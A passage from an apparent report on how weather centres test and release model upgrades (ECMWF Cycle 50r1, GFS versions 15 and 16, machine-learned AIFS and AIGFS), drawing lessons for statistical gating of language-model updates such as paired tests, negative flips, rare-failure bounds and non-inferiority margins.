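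Geer warns especially against "trawling", trying several variants and keeping whichever scores best. It is better to choose a variant using other evidence and then test that one at length. For a change in how the system handles cloud, the evidence could be independent measurements of clouds. AI companies can trawl easily because they can train many variants of a model. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. A second test on new questions would remove this bias.

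### From days to questions

For a language model, benchmark questions take the place of days. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing the two models' answers question by question, and gives a formula for the number of independent questions a test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the paired differences and δ is the change to detect. The two constants set a 5% chance of a false result and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a plausible variance of 1/9, detecting a 3-point change takes 969 questions.

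Questions can be correlated as well. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score. The 9,622 questions gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, a much larger loss than ECMWF has with its paired forecasts.

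AI companies have an advantage over weather centres because they can ask a model the same question as often as they like, while each day's weather happens only once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise due to varying answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing or averaging. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

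However, repeated answers can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. A company could measure a model's performance on 164 problems almost perfectly and still know little about how well the model handles customers' programming tasks.

### Eighty lost answers behind a half-point gain

Suppose a company tests its model in service and a candidate on the same 2,000 questions. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.5%:

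| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 1,720 | 80 |
| **Old model wrong** | 90 | 110 |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which statisticians have used since 1947. The test ignores the 1,830 questions on which the models were both right or both wrong, because these don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of the other 170 questions is like a coin toss. The net result of 170 tosses has a standard deviation of √170, or about 13. The candidate's net gain is 90 − 80 = 10, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If the models were equally good, the candidate would show a gain at least this large roughly one time in four.

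The company therefore can't tell whether the candidate is better. It would need about 27,000 questions, by Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of confirming a real half-point gain at this rate of disagreement. But it knows that the candidate failed on 80 questions that the old model got right. These failures, called negative flips, make up 4% of the test. They don't show up in the average because gains on other questions offset them.

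Some negative flips happen by chance. Kübler and colleagues found that even rerunning a model, or moving it to different hardware or software, changed the score on 1.3–2.8% of questions. If both versions get a question right half the time, a single comparison will show a negative flip on it one time in four. The company can ask both versions the 80 lost questions several more times to see which losses recur.

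Kübler and colleagues argue against using the number of flips to decide whether a model has got worse. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, changed the score on 8.7% of questions with no measurable loss of accuracy. Another changed it on 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a highly significant drop. Their argument holds for average accuracy, but new correct answers to other questions don't help a customer whose software depended on the lost ones, so a gate needs to count negative flips (right answers that became wrong) separately.

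Most companies use several benchmarks, which raises the problem of multiple comparisons again. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling all the questions, testing the benchmark with the most significant drop, or combining the benchmarks' separate significance results by a standard method. Pooling works best when a loss is spread across benchmarks, and testing the most significant drop works best when the loss is confined to one. They flag a model if any of the three methods finds a significant loss, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. With about 20,000 questions, two of the methods found a 0.3-point drop in a larger Llama model significant at the 5% level.

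An overall score can easily miss changes in particular aspects of a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained a model on harmful medical advice and tested seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall score didn't change, although two aspects shifted clearly. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two before measuring them again, because selecting the largest effects from a first run can pick out chance results.

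### Failures too rare to see

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. Suppose a candidate model shows no failures of a certain kind in 3,000 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the test can't rule out rates below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures in ten million conversations.

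As a rule of thumb, a model with no failures in n trials could still fail at a rate as high as about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If a company gets its 3,000 trials by running 30 prompts 100 times each, it has tested only 30 situations.

Comparing two rare rates is even harder. A company needs about 23,500 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. So a test that looks very large by benchmark standards could miss a failure that has become twice as common.

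People can't read that many conversations, so companies use another language model as a judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for them. A company first has people check a small sample, and uses it to estimate how often the judge catches real failures (TPR) and how often it wrongly flags good replies (FPR). If the highest tolerable failure rate is α, the judge will flag a share of replies equal to

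FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

when the model is exactly at that limit. The candidate passes only if the judge flags clearly fewer, after allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates.

For rare failures this soon becomes difficult. Suppose the acceptable failure rate is at most 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 5% of good replies. It will flag 5.85% of the replies from a model at the limit and 5% of those from a perfect model, a gap of only 0.85 points. If people check 1,000 good replies to estimate the judge's 5% error rate, that estimate alone has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Running the judge on another million replies wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. The company needs more human checks or a judge that raises fewer false alarms.

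### How large a loss to allow

If a candidate is blocked only when a test finds a significant loss, a smaller test makes it easier for a worse model to pass, because small tests rarely find one. With Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest change that could be reliably detected was 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. Where it was 23 points, a candidate that complied with such requests 10 points more often would usually pass.

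A non-inferiority margin reverses the burden of proof. The company decides in advance the largest loss it will tolerate, and the candidate passes only if the test shows that its loss is smaller. In the 2,000-question example, the measured gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.65, so the lower 95% limit is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.65, or about −0.6 points. The candidate would pass with a margin of 1 point but fail with a margin of 0.5 points, even though its score went up.

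The company has to set the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose one that the candidate meets. On the Cycle 50r1 scorecard, a margin for tropical temperature would have settled in advance whether the loss there was acceptable. A sensible margin depends on how much harm a failure does. One percentage point is 100,000 cases in ten million conversations, which may be tolerable for clumsy phrasing but not for dangerous medical advice. The company should also compare each candidate with an older, fixed version, because small losses can add up. Five successive updates that each lose 0.9 points would all meet a 1-point margin against their predecessors but lose 4.5 points in total.

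A stricter margin requires a larger test. If two equally good versions disagree on 8.5% of questions, as in the example, the test needs about 5,300 questions to give the candidate an 80% chance of meeting a 1-point margin. A half-point margin requires 21,000 questions, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires more than 500,000.

False alarms can also do harm, because a blocked update may contain repairs that users need. Feng and colleagues weigh the risk of certifying an unreliable model against that of withholding a safe and useful one. The more checks a gate has, the more often it will block a good candidate. If a gate runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level and blocks any candidate with a significant loss on at least one, it will block 64% of candidates that are no worse than the model in service.

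Non-inferiority tests can be even harder to pass. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 90% takes nearly three times as many questions in every test. A company with a limited testing budget can therefore set strict margins for only a few behaviours and has to judge the rest less formally, as ECMWF does with its scorecard.

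## Running the old and new weather models side by side

After a new model passes tests on past weather, weather centres run it alongside the old one for weeks or months. Both models use the same live observations to forecast the same days, and users keep receiving the old model's forecasts as the official ones.

A parallel run is a slow way to measure accuracy, because it produces new cases only in real time. By Geer's figures, a month of two forecasts a day is enough to establish a change in the five-day scores only if the change is about 1.3% or more. A typical update to ECMWF's system changes the scores by less than half that much. Centres therefore rely on retrospective runs to measure small differences, and use the parallel run to look for problems that retrospective runs can't show.

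Developers who test a model on the same past dates through many rounds of adjustment may fit it to those dates without meaning to. They can't fit it to next month's weather, and a machine-learned model can't have trained on that weather.

The candidate model also has to finish on time. Yang and Manikin (2020), in *GFS V16.0.0*, report that version 16 of the US model needed 158 minutes to prepare the observations, build the analysis and make the forecast, 24 minutes more than version 15. It also raised peak use of computer nodes from 396 to 760. A retrospective run has no deadline, so it wouldn't show whether the new version can run within the daily schedule.

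Finally, a parallel run lets other people examine the candidate model. Forecasters can compare its maps with the current ones while deciding what to tell the public, and companies can feed its output into their software.

### Two months for repairs, then a freeze

ECMWF splits its parallel run into two phases. In the beta phase, which lasts about two months, the candidate moves from the research department's experiments into a copy of the live production system. Buizza and colleagues explain that ECMWF first makes sure the candidate produces exactly the same numbers there as in the final research experiment. Any difference would mean the move itself had changed something.

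ECMWF can still fix faults during this phase, even if a fix changes the forecasts, but it documents every such change. Users receive only part of the data, to check that their software can handle it. ECMWF asks them not to rely on the data yet, because the candidate model may still change or restart.

In the next phase, the release-candidate phase, the candidate runs at or close to real time, users receive all its products, and ECMWF allows no further changes that would affect the results. This phase lasts one month for ordinary upgrades and three months for high-impact ones, such as an increase in resolution. Without this freeze, if ECMWF fixed a fault in the third week of a four-week test, most of the test results would come from a version that never goes into service.

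Cycle 50r1 went through these steps between September 2025 and May 2026:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | ECMWF declares the cycle ready and begins the move to production |
| 19 February 2026 | The frozen release candidate starts |
| 14 April | The release candidate of the machine-learned AIFS v2 starts |
| 30 April | ECMWF stops users from editing their data orders |
| 12 May, 06 UTC run | Both systems enter service |

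The dates slipped. ECMWF (2025) planned to start the frozen phase in late January, and in February it still expected to switch in late April. The AIFS slipped further, as its frozen phase was due to start within a couple of weeks, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026), but started after eight. The machine-learned model therefore had four weeks of frozen testing, compared with almost twelve for the physics-based one.

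Under the 2018 rule, Cycle 50r1 might have needed only a month, because its resolution didn't change. ECMWF promised users at least two months, probably because the upgrade changed file names and how the data were organised. It told all users to test the new data, whatever service they paid for. Those with access to the ordering system could adjust a test copy of their order, send themselves sample files, and set a switch to "Ready to Migrate" when everything worked, so that ECMWF had a record of who was ready. Their test orders went live on 12 May. Users couldn't block the upgrade by leaving the switch unset; ECMWF kept their old orders and made only the changes it had to.

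ECMWF's scientists used the parallel run to check particular changes in live weather. For example, they had deliberately narrowed the ensemble's range of wind forecasts, so Chevallier and colleagues compared the old and new ensembles for Storm Harry, which passed Sicily in January 2026, and for a snowstorm on the US east coast in February. They also tracked Baltic sea ice, which grew faster in the new version that winter. Such comparisons can show forecasters what a narrower range looks like when they need to use it, though a few storms can't establish that an ensemble is better.

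Testing also led ECMWF to drop a planned product, snow depth, from version 2 of the AIFS. Snow depth was already in the test files, but a staff member explained on ECMWF's user forum that the centre couldn't resolve some problems in time. Dropping it let ECMWF release the rest of the upgrade on schedule.

### Two repairs that spoiled a tested model

The US upgrade to GFS version 15 shows what can happen when developers repair a model during its evaluation. The Environmental Modeling Center froze the code on 7 March 2018 and started the parallel run on 1 April. Forecasters evaluated the new version from late May to early September. Three years of retrospective runs looked good overall. In October, the director's office of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, the part of the Weather Service that runs the models, approved the switch for that winter.

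By then the developers had changed the frozen code twice. Gross (2019) describes both changes in *Status update on GFSv15 (FV3-based GFS)*. Snow on the ground wasn't melting properly in warm conditions, so in July the developers changed how the model passed snow amounts to its land surface. In September they corrected an error in how the model calculated the sun's angle.

Both repairs corrected real errors, but both had side effects. The snow repair made too much snow pile up in storms with temperatures near freezing. Correcting the solar angle cooled the lower atmosphere, where the model was already too cold. As in the earlier example of clouds and soil, one error had probably been hiding part of another.

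As an example of the snow error, suppose a storm drops 20 mm of water at near-freezing temperatures, and 30% of it falls as snow. The land surface should receive 6 mm of water as snow, or roughly 6 cm of fresh snow if the snow is ten times as deep as the water it contains. But the repaired model calculated snowfall from all the precipitation that fell in cold conditions. If it counted the whole 20 mm, it would put 20 cm of snow on the ground. The cold bias made the error worse because it produced these conditions more often.

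Three winters of retrospective runs didn't reveal the problem, most likely because the centre did them before it repaired the model. It made the repairs in July and September, when there is little snow in the United States. So the centre seems to have first tested the repaired model on a northern winter in the parallel run, after the director's office had approved it.

That winter, developers and outside forecasters saw the excess snow and the cold in the live forecasts. The centre also found that a wrong setting for how much water vapour air can hold over ice was making corrections in the polar analysis too cold. The National Weather Service paused the switch on 26 February 2019. Its *GFS Version 15 Model Implementation Schedule is Paused* (2019) calls the feedback from people examining the output "crucial in improving the model". It also reports that the cold bias worsened after late September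 2018, which fits the timing of the correction to the solar angle.

Luck also helped. If the switch had been on schedule, the faulty version would have gone into service in midwinter, a few weeks before the pause.

The developers then based the snow amount on the share of precipitation that reaches the ground frozen. They also let radiation interact differently with rain, snow, ice and other cloud particles, depending on properties such as size, and corrected the setting for water vapour over ice.

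This time the centre tested the changes in winter weather. It reran the whole system from mid-December 2018 until it caught up with real time, and added two months of the 2018 hurricane season. The new version, 15.1, forecast clearly less cold and snow, especially in the first four days, and kept the main benefits of version 15. But the centre had far less evidence for 15.1 than for the version it had approved in October. Forecasts of an Arctic outbreak in January and a storm in February were still too cold, and the model still predicted too much snow in the medium range.

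The Weather Service lifted the pause on 6 May. In *Upgrade to the GFS to V15.1*, Gross (2019) wrote that the service had acted on concerns from the weather community and was now confident in the upgrade's overall advantages. Version 15.1 took over on 12 June 2019. The service planned to keep version 14 running in parallel through September, so users would have more than three months after the switch to compare the two.

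The National Weather Service told users about the remaining faults in *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to V15.1 Effective June 12, 2019* (2019). Version 15.1 occasionally forecast too much snow in the medium range, and it had a persistent cold bias that grew with forecast length. Version 16 reduced the bias in the cool season, but it didn't enter service until March 2021.

ECMWF's rules would have prevented only part of this. Its freeze would have kept both repairs out of the final weeks of testing. But if ECMWF had made the snow repair in July and then frozen the model for a month, the test would have ended before the first snow. After a repair, a centre also needs to rerun the model on the kind of weather the repair affects, as the US developers did in 2019.

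### What forecasters saw in version 16

For version 16 of the US model, the National Hurricane Center had required three years of retrospective runs, which test the model on past weather. The Environmental Modeling Center's *GFS.v16 Implementation* (2020) lists a lack of resources for these runs as a risk and proposes a shorter period. The team ran about a year, from May 2019 to May 2020, plus six weeks of the 2018 hurricane season. The parallel run began on 19 May 2020.

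The developers made a repair during these tests too. Partway through both the retrospective and the real-time runs, they corrected the calculation of CAPE, a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms. Yang and Manikin's summary of the scores gives the CAPE results for the real-time run only.

The average scores showed a small, statistically significant improvement. For the height of the 500 hPa level five days ahead, the anomaly correlation rose from 0.888 to 0.895. The centre also chose 50 past weather events for closer study and asked a team of forecasters from the Weather Service's regions and national centres to examine the ones that mattered in their areas. The forecasters rated each aspect of a forecast from −3 (version 15 clearly better) to +3 (version 16 clearly better). The National Weather Service's *GFSv16 Evaluation* (2020) gives these average ratings:

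| Aspect | Days 1–3 | Days 4–6 | Days 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale weather pattern | +0.07 | +0.59 | +0.35 |
| Amount of rain and snow | +0.27 | +0.63 | +0.17 |
| Thunderstorm energy (CAPE) | −0.20 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Overall usefulness | +0.26 | +0.57 | +0.34 |

The forecasters found the largest gains four to six days ahead, where the average scores had also improved. Their average rating was negative only for thunderstorm energy in the first three days.

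The team also reported how often version 16 was "as good or better". It counted a rating of zero as a success, because a new version is acceptable if it matches the old one. By this measure, version 16 succeeded in 75% of the short-range ratings for thunderstorm energy, even though the average rating was negative, because many ratings were zero and several were −2 or −3. A high success rate can hide serious losses when most of the ratings are ties.

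The ratings have other weaknesses. The example maps carry the version names, so the forecasters probably knew which version they were rating and may have expected the new one to be better. Some forecasters also looked at very few cases. The Western Region's evaluator studied four events and called the result "basically a toss up", with an uncertainty larger than the differences between the versions.

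But forecasters noticed differences that average scores don't measure. In 2020, forecasters in Alaska followed the remains of Typhoon Bavi. In 20 consecutive runs over five days, version 16 correctly forecast that the storm would enter Bristol Bay. The forecasts from the model in service drifted too far south and shifted back only at the last minute. A steady forecast is more useful than a changing one to a forecaster who has to warn coastal towns several days ahead, even if the two have similar average errors.

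A forecast can be consistent from run to run and still be wrong. For Tropical Storm Marco, version 16 forecast the track better than version 15, but 15 consecutive runs of version 16 predicted a far stronger storm than any run of version 15 did. The evaluators cited this as an example of version 16's general tendency to strengthen tropical storms too much at long range. The same tendency helped with Hurricane Michael in 2018, when version 16 correctly forecast a stronger storm than version 15 did.

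Each region and centre then made an official recommendation. On the atmospheric forecasts, ten of twelve evaluators were in favour, including all six regions and an energy company, FirstEnergy. The Storm Prediction Center and the National Hurricane Center were neutral. The upgrade also replaced a separate wave model, and the Ocean Prediction Center voted against that part. It found that forecasts of wind speed and wave height were worse over the North Atlantic and off the US west coast, and it needs good forecasts of large waves to warn ships.

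The evidence on large waves was mixed. The old wave model scored slightly better overall, but the sample contained few large waves. In two storms, the old model forecast waves on the open sea that were too high, and version 16 may have done better. The Environmental Modeling Center's *GFSv16 OFFICIAL EVALUATION* records that the director's office approved the upgrade on 5 October 2020. A centre with a specific and important use for the model could therefore object to the switch but not block it.

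Evaluators had noticed a different weakness that turned out to matter more. Version 16 mixed the air near the ground too strongly on summer days, which made it too warm and dry. They had also linked the low thunderstorm energy to soil that was too dry. The temperature statistics were less clear because the bias over the United States differed between the summers of 2019 and 2020.

In the summer of 2022, version 16 repeatedly forecast unrealistic heat across the United States, especially over the Plains. Manikin, Bentley and Shields (2023) found in *Extreme GFS Temperature Forecasts During the Summer of 2022* that the model dried out the top layer of soil as each forecast went on. Dry soil has little water to evaporate, so more of the sun's energy heats the air, and strong mixing of the air made the surface hotter and drier still. The error grew with time, so it was worst in the longer forecasts.

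The forecasters had therefore seen the main factors two years earlier, but not how bad the result could be. Retrospective runs over more summers might have shown this. The centre could also have followed up the warning about dry soil with runs for especially hot, dry periods. Instead, the developers left the fix for version 17, which was still years away.

### Thirty days of technical testing and a calm day for the switch

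After the scientific evaluation, the developers hand the code to NCEP Central Operations, the group that runs the models every day. The group then tests for 30 days whether the system runs stably. For version 15.1, the test ran from 3 May to 1 June 2019. Gross described it as the last step, and the final decision depended on its success. The director's approval the previous October had only allowed preparations to go ahead.

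The time between Version 16's approval and its entry into service was longer than ECMWF's whole frozen phase for Cycle 50r1. The developers handed over the code on 9 October 2020. The team planned to begin the technical test on 21 December and switch to the new version on 3 February 2021, but the test ran from 10 February to 12 March, and Central Operations then scheduled the switch for 17 March.

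The GFS upgrade was delayed again when severe storms threatened the southeastern United States and the Weather Service declared a Critical Weather Day. Myckow, who led the data-flow team at Central Operations, told users about the delay. The National Weather Service's *Upgrade NCEP Global Forecast Systems (GFS) to v16* (2021) gave 22 March as the new date.

Under the rule in more recent notices, a switch planned for a Critical Weather Day or a day with other significant weather moves to the next weekday without either. The notices don't include a reason, but it is probably that a failed switch would do the most harm during dangerous weather, when forecasters would also have the least time to interpret an unfamiliar model. A five-day delay matters little after months of testing.

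### Upgrades announced on the day they took effect

Some changes go through a much quicker process. In June 2026, files from the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), the ensemble version of the US model, contained negative values for solar radiation, which are physically impossible. The errors arose because the software stored the numbers with only three significant digits, so the Weather Service raised this to six.

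The National Weather Service's *Upgrade of the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS) to Version 12.3.20* (2026) is dated 15 June at 15:55 UTC (11:55 a.m. Eastern), almost four hours after the nominal start of the 12 UTC run in which the change took effect. The notice left users no time to test the change, but it still included the critical-weather rule.

This short route makes sense because the new software writes three radiation quantities to the files more precisely without changing the forecast calculation. A month of parallel running would have left users with impossible values for another month. The snow repair in version 15 may also have looked small, but it changed what the land surface received and therefore everything the model calculated afterwards. A centre can therefore base the amount of testing on whether a repair affects later steps of the forecast, rather than on how much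 code it changes.

The upgrade of the machine-learned AIGFS to version 1.1 also took effect on the day of its notice, but it was a much larger change. The developers replaced the error measure, trained the model further on four years of US analyses, and included forecasts of up to 72 hours in its training. Any of these changes could alter its forecasts worldwide.

The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) is dated 27 July at 3:20 p.m. Eastern time, more than seven hours after the nominal start of the new version's first run. It gives no scores for the improvements it describes and doesn't mention a parallel run, a comment period before the switch or the critical-weather rule. No earlier notice or public evaluation of version 1.1 seems to exist. The developers may well have tested it thoroughly in-house,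 but users couldn't check the results or try the new output first.

Users had a public record of the old version, although it started late. On 17 June, the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026) announced web pages with scores for the machine-learned models, about six months after version 1.0 entered service and less than six weeks before version 1.1 replaced it. Using the same verification system, Shi (2026) found that version 1.0 had a significantly better anomaly correlation than GFS version 16 and a smaller temperature bias over the United States. Those results can serve as a baseline for version 1.1, but they don't show whether it is better than version 1.0.

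The published documents don't make clear when the cyclone intensity forecasts improved. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, NOAA acknowledged when it launched version 1.0 that the model's intensity forecasts were worse, and promised improvements in later versions. But NOAA's *Change Log* lists, under version 1.0, a new error measure much like the one in the July notice and intensity forecasts comparable to the GFS's. Somebody may have filed a description of the newer model under the old version number.

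Cost is a weak reason to skip a public test, because machine-learned weather models need so little computing that running two versions for a month should cost very little. ECMWF gave users four weeks with AIFS v2 before replacing the old version, even though it had to coordinate the switch with a new physics-based model.

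## What weather model upgrades broke in systems that depend on them

Many users feed a weather model's numbers into software that calculates something else, such as tomorrow's output from a wind farm. A downstream system is any software, statistical correction or workflow that uses a model's output as its input. People tune these systems to the model they have, including its errors, so a new version that forecasts the weather better can still make the downstream results worse.

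When ECMWF upgraded the IFS from Cycle 49r1 to Cycle 50r1 in May 2026, it could study the effects on dependent systems closely because some of those systems were its own. The machine-learned AIFS starts every forecast from the IFS's analysis, and a program called ecPoint corrects the IFS's rainfall forecasts. ECMWF had to retrain the AIFS and rebuild ecPoint's rules.

### Five models with a new starting point

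Since 2023, ECMWF had also run machine-learned models from other organisations as an experiment. By early 2026 there were four, each making two forecasts a day from the IFS analysis. Before the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, tested how the new analyses would affect forecast errors in these four models and the AIFS. They started the unchanged models from Cycle 50r1 analyses for 21 January to 20 March 2026 and compared the errors with those from runs started from Cycle 49r1 analyses.

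| Model | Developer | Fine-tuned? | Accuracy with 50r1 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | No | About the same |
| FourCastNet | Nvidia | No | About the same |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Yes | Worse, with the largest losses |
| Aurora | Microsoft Research | Yes | Worse |
| AIFS Single v1.1 | ECMWF | Yes | Worse |

The IFS's own forecasts improved over the same period, so the new analyses were probably better than the old, but none of the machine-learned models clearly benefited from them.

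The team scored each upper-air forecast against the analysis from the cycle it had started from, so part of the difference in scores could come from using different analyses. ECMWF's ordinary tests have the same problem. But the pattern was broadly similar when the team scored near-surface temperature and wind against weather station observations, although those results varied more and AIFS v1.1 tended to improve at longer range.

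Two months of twice-daily forecasts gives 118 cases for each model. By Geer's figures for the IFS, that is enough to detect a change of about 1% in the five-day scores, so a loss smaller than that could still be reported as "about the same".

GraphCast's average temperature error over the northern hemisphere was similar with either set of analyses, but its forecasts for six days ahead became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and their errors there grew. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice may be the reason. Pangu-Weather's six-day forecast map hardly changed.

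### Why fine-tuned models lost more

All five models learned mainly from ERA5, which ECMWF produced with Cycle 41r2, the version in service in 2016. Analyses from later cycles differ slightly from ERA5, so a model trained only on ERA5 gets unfamiliar input every day. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on recent analyses, reduces this mismatch and improves the forecasts, but it also ties the model more closely to the cycle that produced those analyses.

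Suppose the IFS analysis is always 1 °C too warm over some sea ice, and a fine-tuned model has learned to subtract 1 °C from its forecasts downwind. If a new cycle removes the error, the model will still subtract 1 °C, and its forecasts there will be 1 °C too cold. A model that never learned the correction won't have this problem, although its forecasts before the upgrade were too warm.

The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If three of the five models had got worse for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, there would still be a one in ten chance that those three were the fine-tuned ones. The models also differ in design. A stricter test would compare two copies of the same model, one fine-tuned and one not.

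Developers still have reason to fine-tune despite this result. Haiden and colleagues found that the best machine-learned models were ahead of the IFS by about a third of a forecast day, and that this lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on newer analyses. Pangu-Weather was stable when its input changed, but it was no longer especially accurate, and by 2025 the IFS had slightly overtaken it in the upper air.

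ECMWF stopped running the four external models when Cycle 50r1 entered service. The losses prompted the discussion, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also give other reasons for stopping. Aurora and Pangu-Weather don't forecast rain, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had replaced those two models with ones that forecast probabilities. Weather services in Germany, Canada and the United States had also begun to publish forecasts from machine-learned models that they keep up to date. ECMWF removed the external models from its charts, but anyone can still run them on its open data.

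The team warned other organisations that fine-tune models on ECMWF analyses to expect similar losses. NOAA fine-tuned its AIGFS on US analyses, so AIGFS may be similarly vulnerable to GFS upgrades.

### Five months of data for the new AIFS

ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* explains that the ensemble version of the AIFS also got worse with the new analyses, so both versions had to change on the same day as the IFS. The developers had five months of analyses from early versions of Cycle 50r1 for retraining.

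*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two strategies they tried. The first was to finish with a round of training on the new analyses alone. Depending on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, the network either learned the particular weather of those five months too closely or learned too little about how the new analyses behave. The second strategy was to mix the new analyses with several years of older ones in the last stage of training. This worked better, and ECMWF used it for version 2.

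Whether version 2 looks like an improvement depends on the comparison:

| Comparison, January–March 2026 | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single v2 from 50r1, v1.1 from 49r1 | Each version's starting analyses | v2 mostly better for five days, but up to 30% worse for Arctic temperature at 2 metres |
| AIFS Single v2 and v1.1, both from 50r1 | 50r1 analyses | v2 better overall |
| AIFS ENS v2 and the IFS, both from 50r1 | Observations | AIFS generally still better for Arctic temperature at 2 metres |

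Some invented numbers show how the first two results can both be true. Suppose version 1.1's average error in the Arctic was 2.0 °C with the old analyses and would have been 3.0 °C with the new ones. If version 2's error is 2.6 °C, that is 30% higher than users had before, but 13% lower than they would have had if ECMWF had upgraded only the IFS. Users deciding whether to trust the new forecasts need the comparison with the old service. The second comparison was more useful to ECMWF, which had already decided to upgrade the IFS. Neither comparison shows whether ECMWF should have delayed that upgrade until the AIFS was ready.

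The Arctic loss comes from snow on sea ice, which Cycle 50r1 represents more realistically. This changes near-surface temperatures, and version 2 hasn't fully learned the new pattern. Chantry and colleagues find the losses in near-surface temperature less evident when they score the forecasts against observations. This is only limited reassurance, because there are few weather stations on the sea ice, where the loss is largest.

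The season of the training data may have made the problem worse. A user on ECMWF's forum mentioned a figure in which some of the new analyses used for fine-tuning came from May to August 2024. If most of the five months were in summer, the network was fine-tuned on little of the new version's Arctic winter data before it had to forecast a winter. Chantry and colleagues expect more data, covering more of the year, to help version 3. The same user wanted to check how well AIFS v1.1 performed with the new analyses in summer, but could find no new analyses from before November 2025.

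Version 2 also smooths its forecasts less than version 1.1. This slightly worsened its RMSE and anomaly correlation, but ECMWF considers the forecasts more useful. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the upgrade added products, including waves and more land-surface fields.

The AIFS will probably need this kind of work again. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) recommends regular fine-tuning on recent analyses to adapt the model to new IFS cycles. ECMWF makes the new analyses itself, so it can start months before an upgrade, while an outside company usually has to wait for the test data.

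### A variable that changed its meaning

The IFS calculates rain in two parts. Its convection scheme handles showers and thunderstorms, which are often too small for the model's grid to resolve, and its large-scale scheme handles rain from widespread cloud. In earlier cycles, rain from the convection scheme reached the ground where it formed, so showers that began over the sea didn't move inland as they should. ECMWF listed this fault around 2014, with errors of 10 mm or more in the worst cases.

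Cycle 50r1 reduces the problem by passing some of the rain and snow, normally 40%, from the convection scheme to the large-scale scheme, where the wind can carry it. ECMWF compared rainfall forecasts over Europe and the United States with radar and found that they had improved. But the output called "convective precipitation" no longer includes the rain and snow passed to the large-scale scheme.

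This mattered to ecPoint, which estimates what a rain gauge at a single spot might measure. As with wind, the IFS forecasts only the average for a grid cell, but a shower can soak one village and miss the next. To allow for this, ecPoint uses a decision tree. It sorts each forecast by a series of variables until it reaches a "leaf", which holds a set of factors for multiplying the forecast rain. The result is a range of equally likely gauge readings. At the top of the tree is the convective ratio:

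convective ratio = convective precipitation / total precipitation

Suppose the old IFS forecasts 10 mm of rain, 8 mm of it from the convection scheme, a ratio of 0.8. If the new version forecasts the same total but moves 40% of the convective rain to the large-scale scheme, the convective part falls to 4.8 mm and the ratio to 0.48. The old tree typically divided the ratio at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the same shower would drop from the highest of four classes to the second lowest. ecPoint would then probably give it factors meant for more even rain, and would underestimate the chance of both a downpour and a dry spot.

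A technical test could easily have missed this change. The variable kept its name and the ratio still lay between 0 and 1, so a program could keep reading it without an error. Users who had built their own corrections on convective precipitation had to notice the change in the documentation or in their results. Prompts written for one version of a language model can stop working on the next in a similar way.

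ECMWF recalibrates ecPoint for every cycle, but the revision for Cycle 50r1 was much larger (ECMWF, 2026). The old tree had about 400 leaves, each requiring at least 200 or so past cases in the calibration data. There are now separate trees for rain over 6, 12 and 24 hours, each with about 1,400 leaves and a minimum of about 2,000 cases per leaf. Each tree therefore requires at least about 2.8 million cases, compared with about 80,000 before.

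The developers kept the convective ratio at the top, partly for continuity with the old products. Because it had become a weaker sign of showers, they gave more weight to a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms. They also added the dewpoint depression, which is large when the air near the ground is dry. A user had reported in 2025 that ecPoint was forecasting too much rain, and tests with both cycles showed that the IFS typically forecasts too much in dry air and too little in very moist air. The rebuild therefore also corrected a fault that predated the upgrade. ECMWF expects the new products to help users more than the old ones, but its announcement includes no scores.

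### Rain from a cloudless sky

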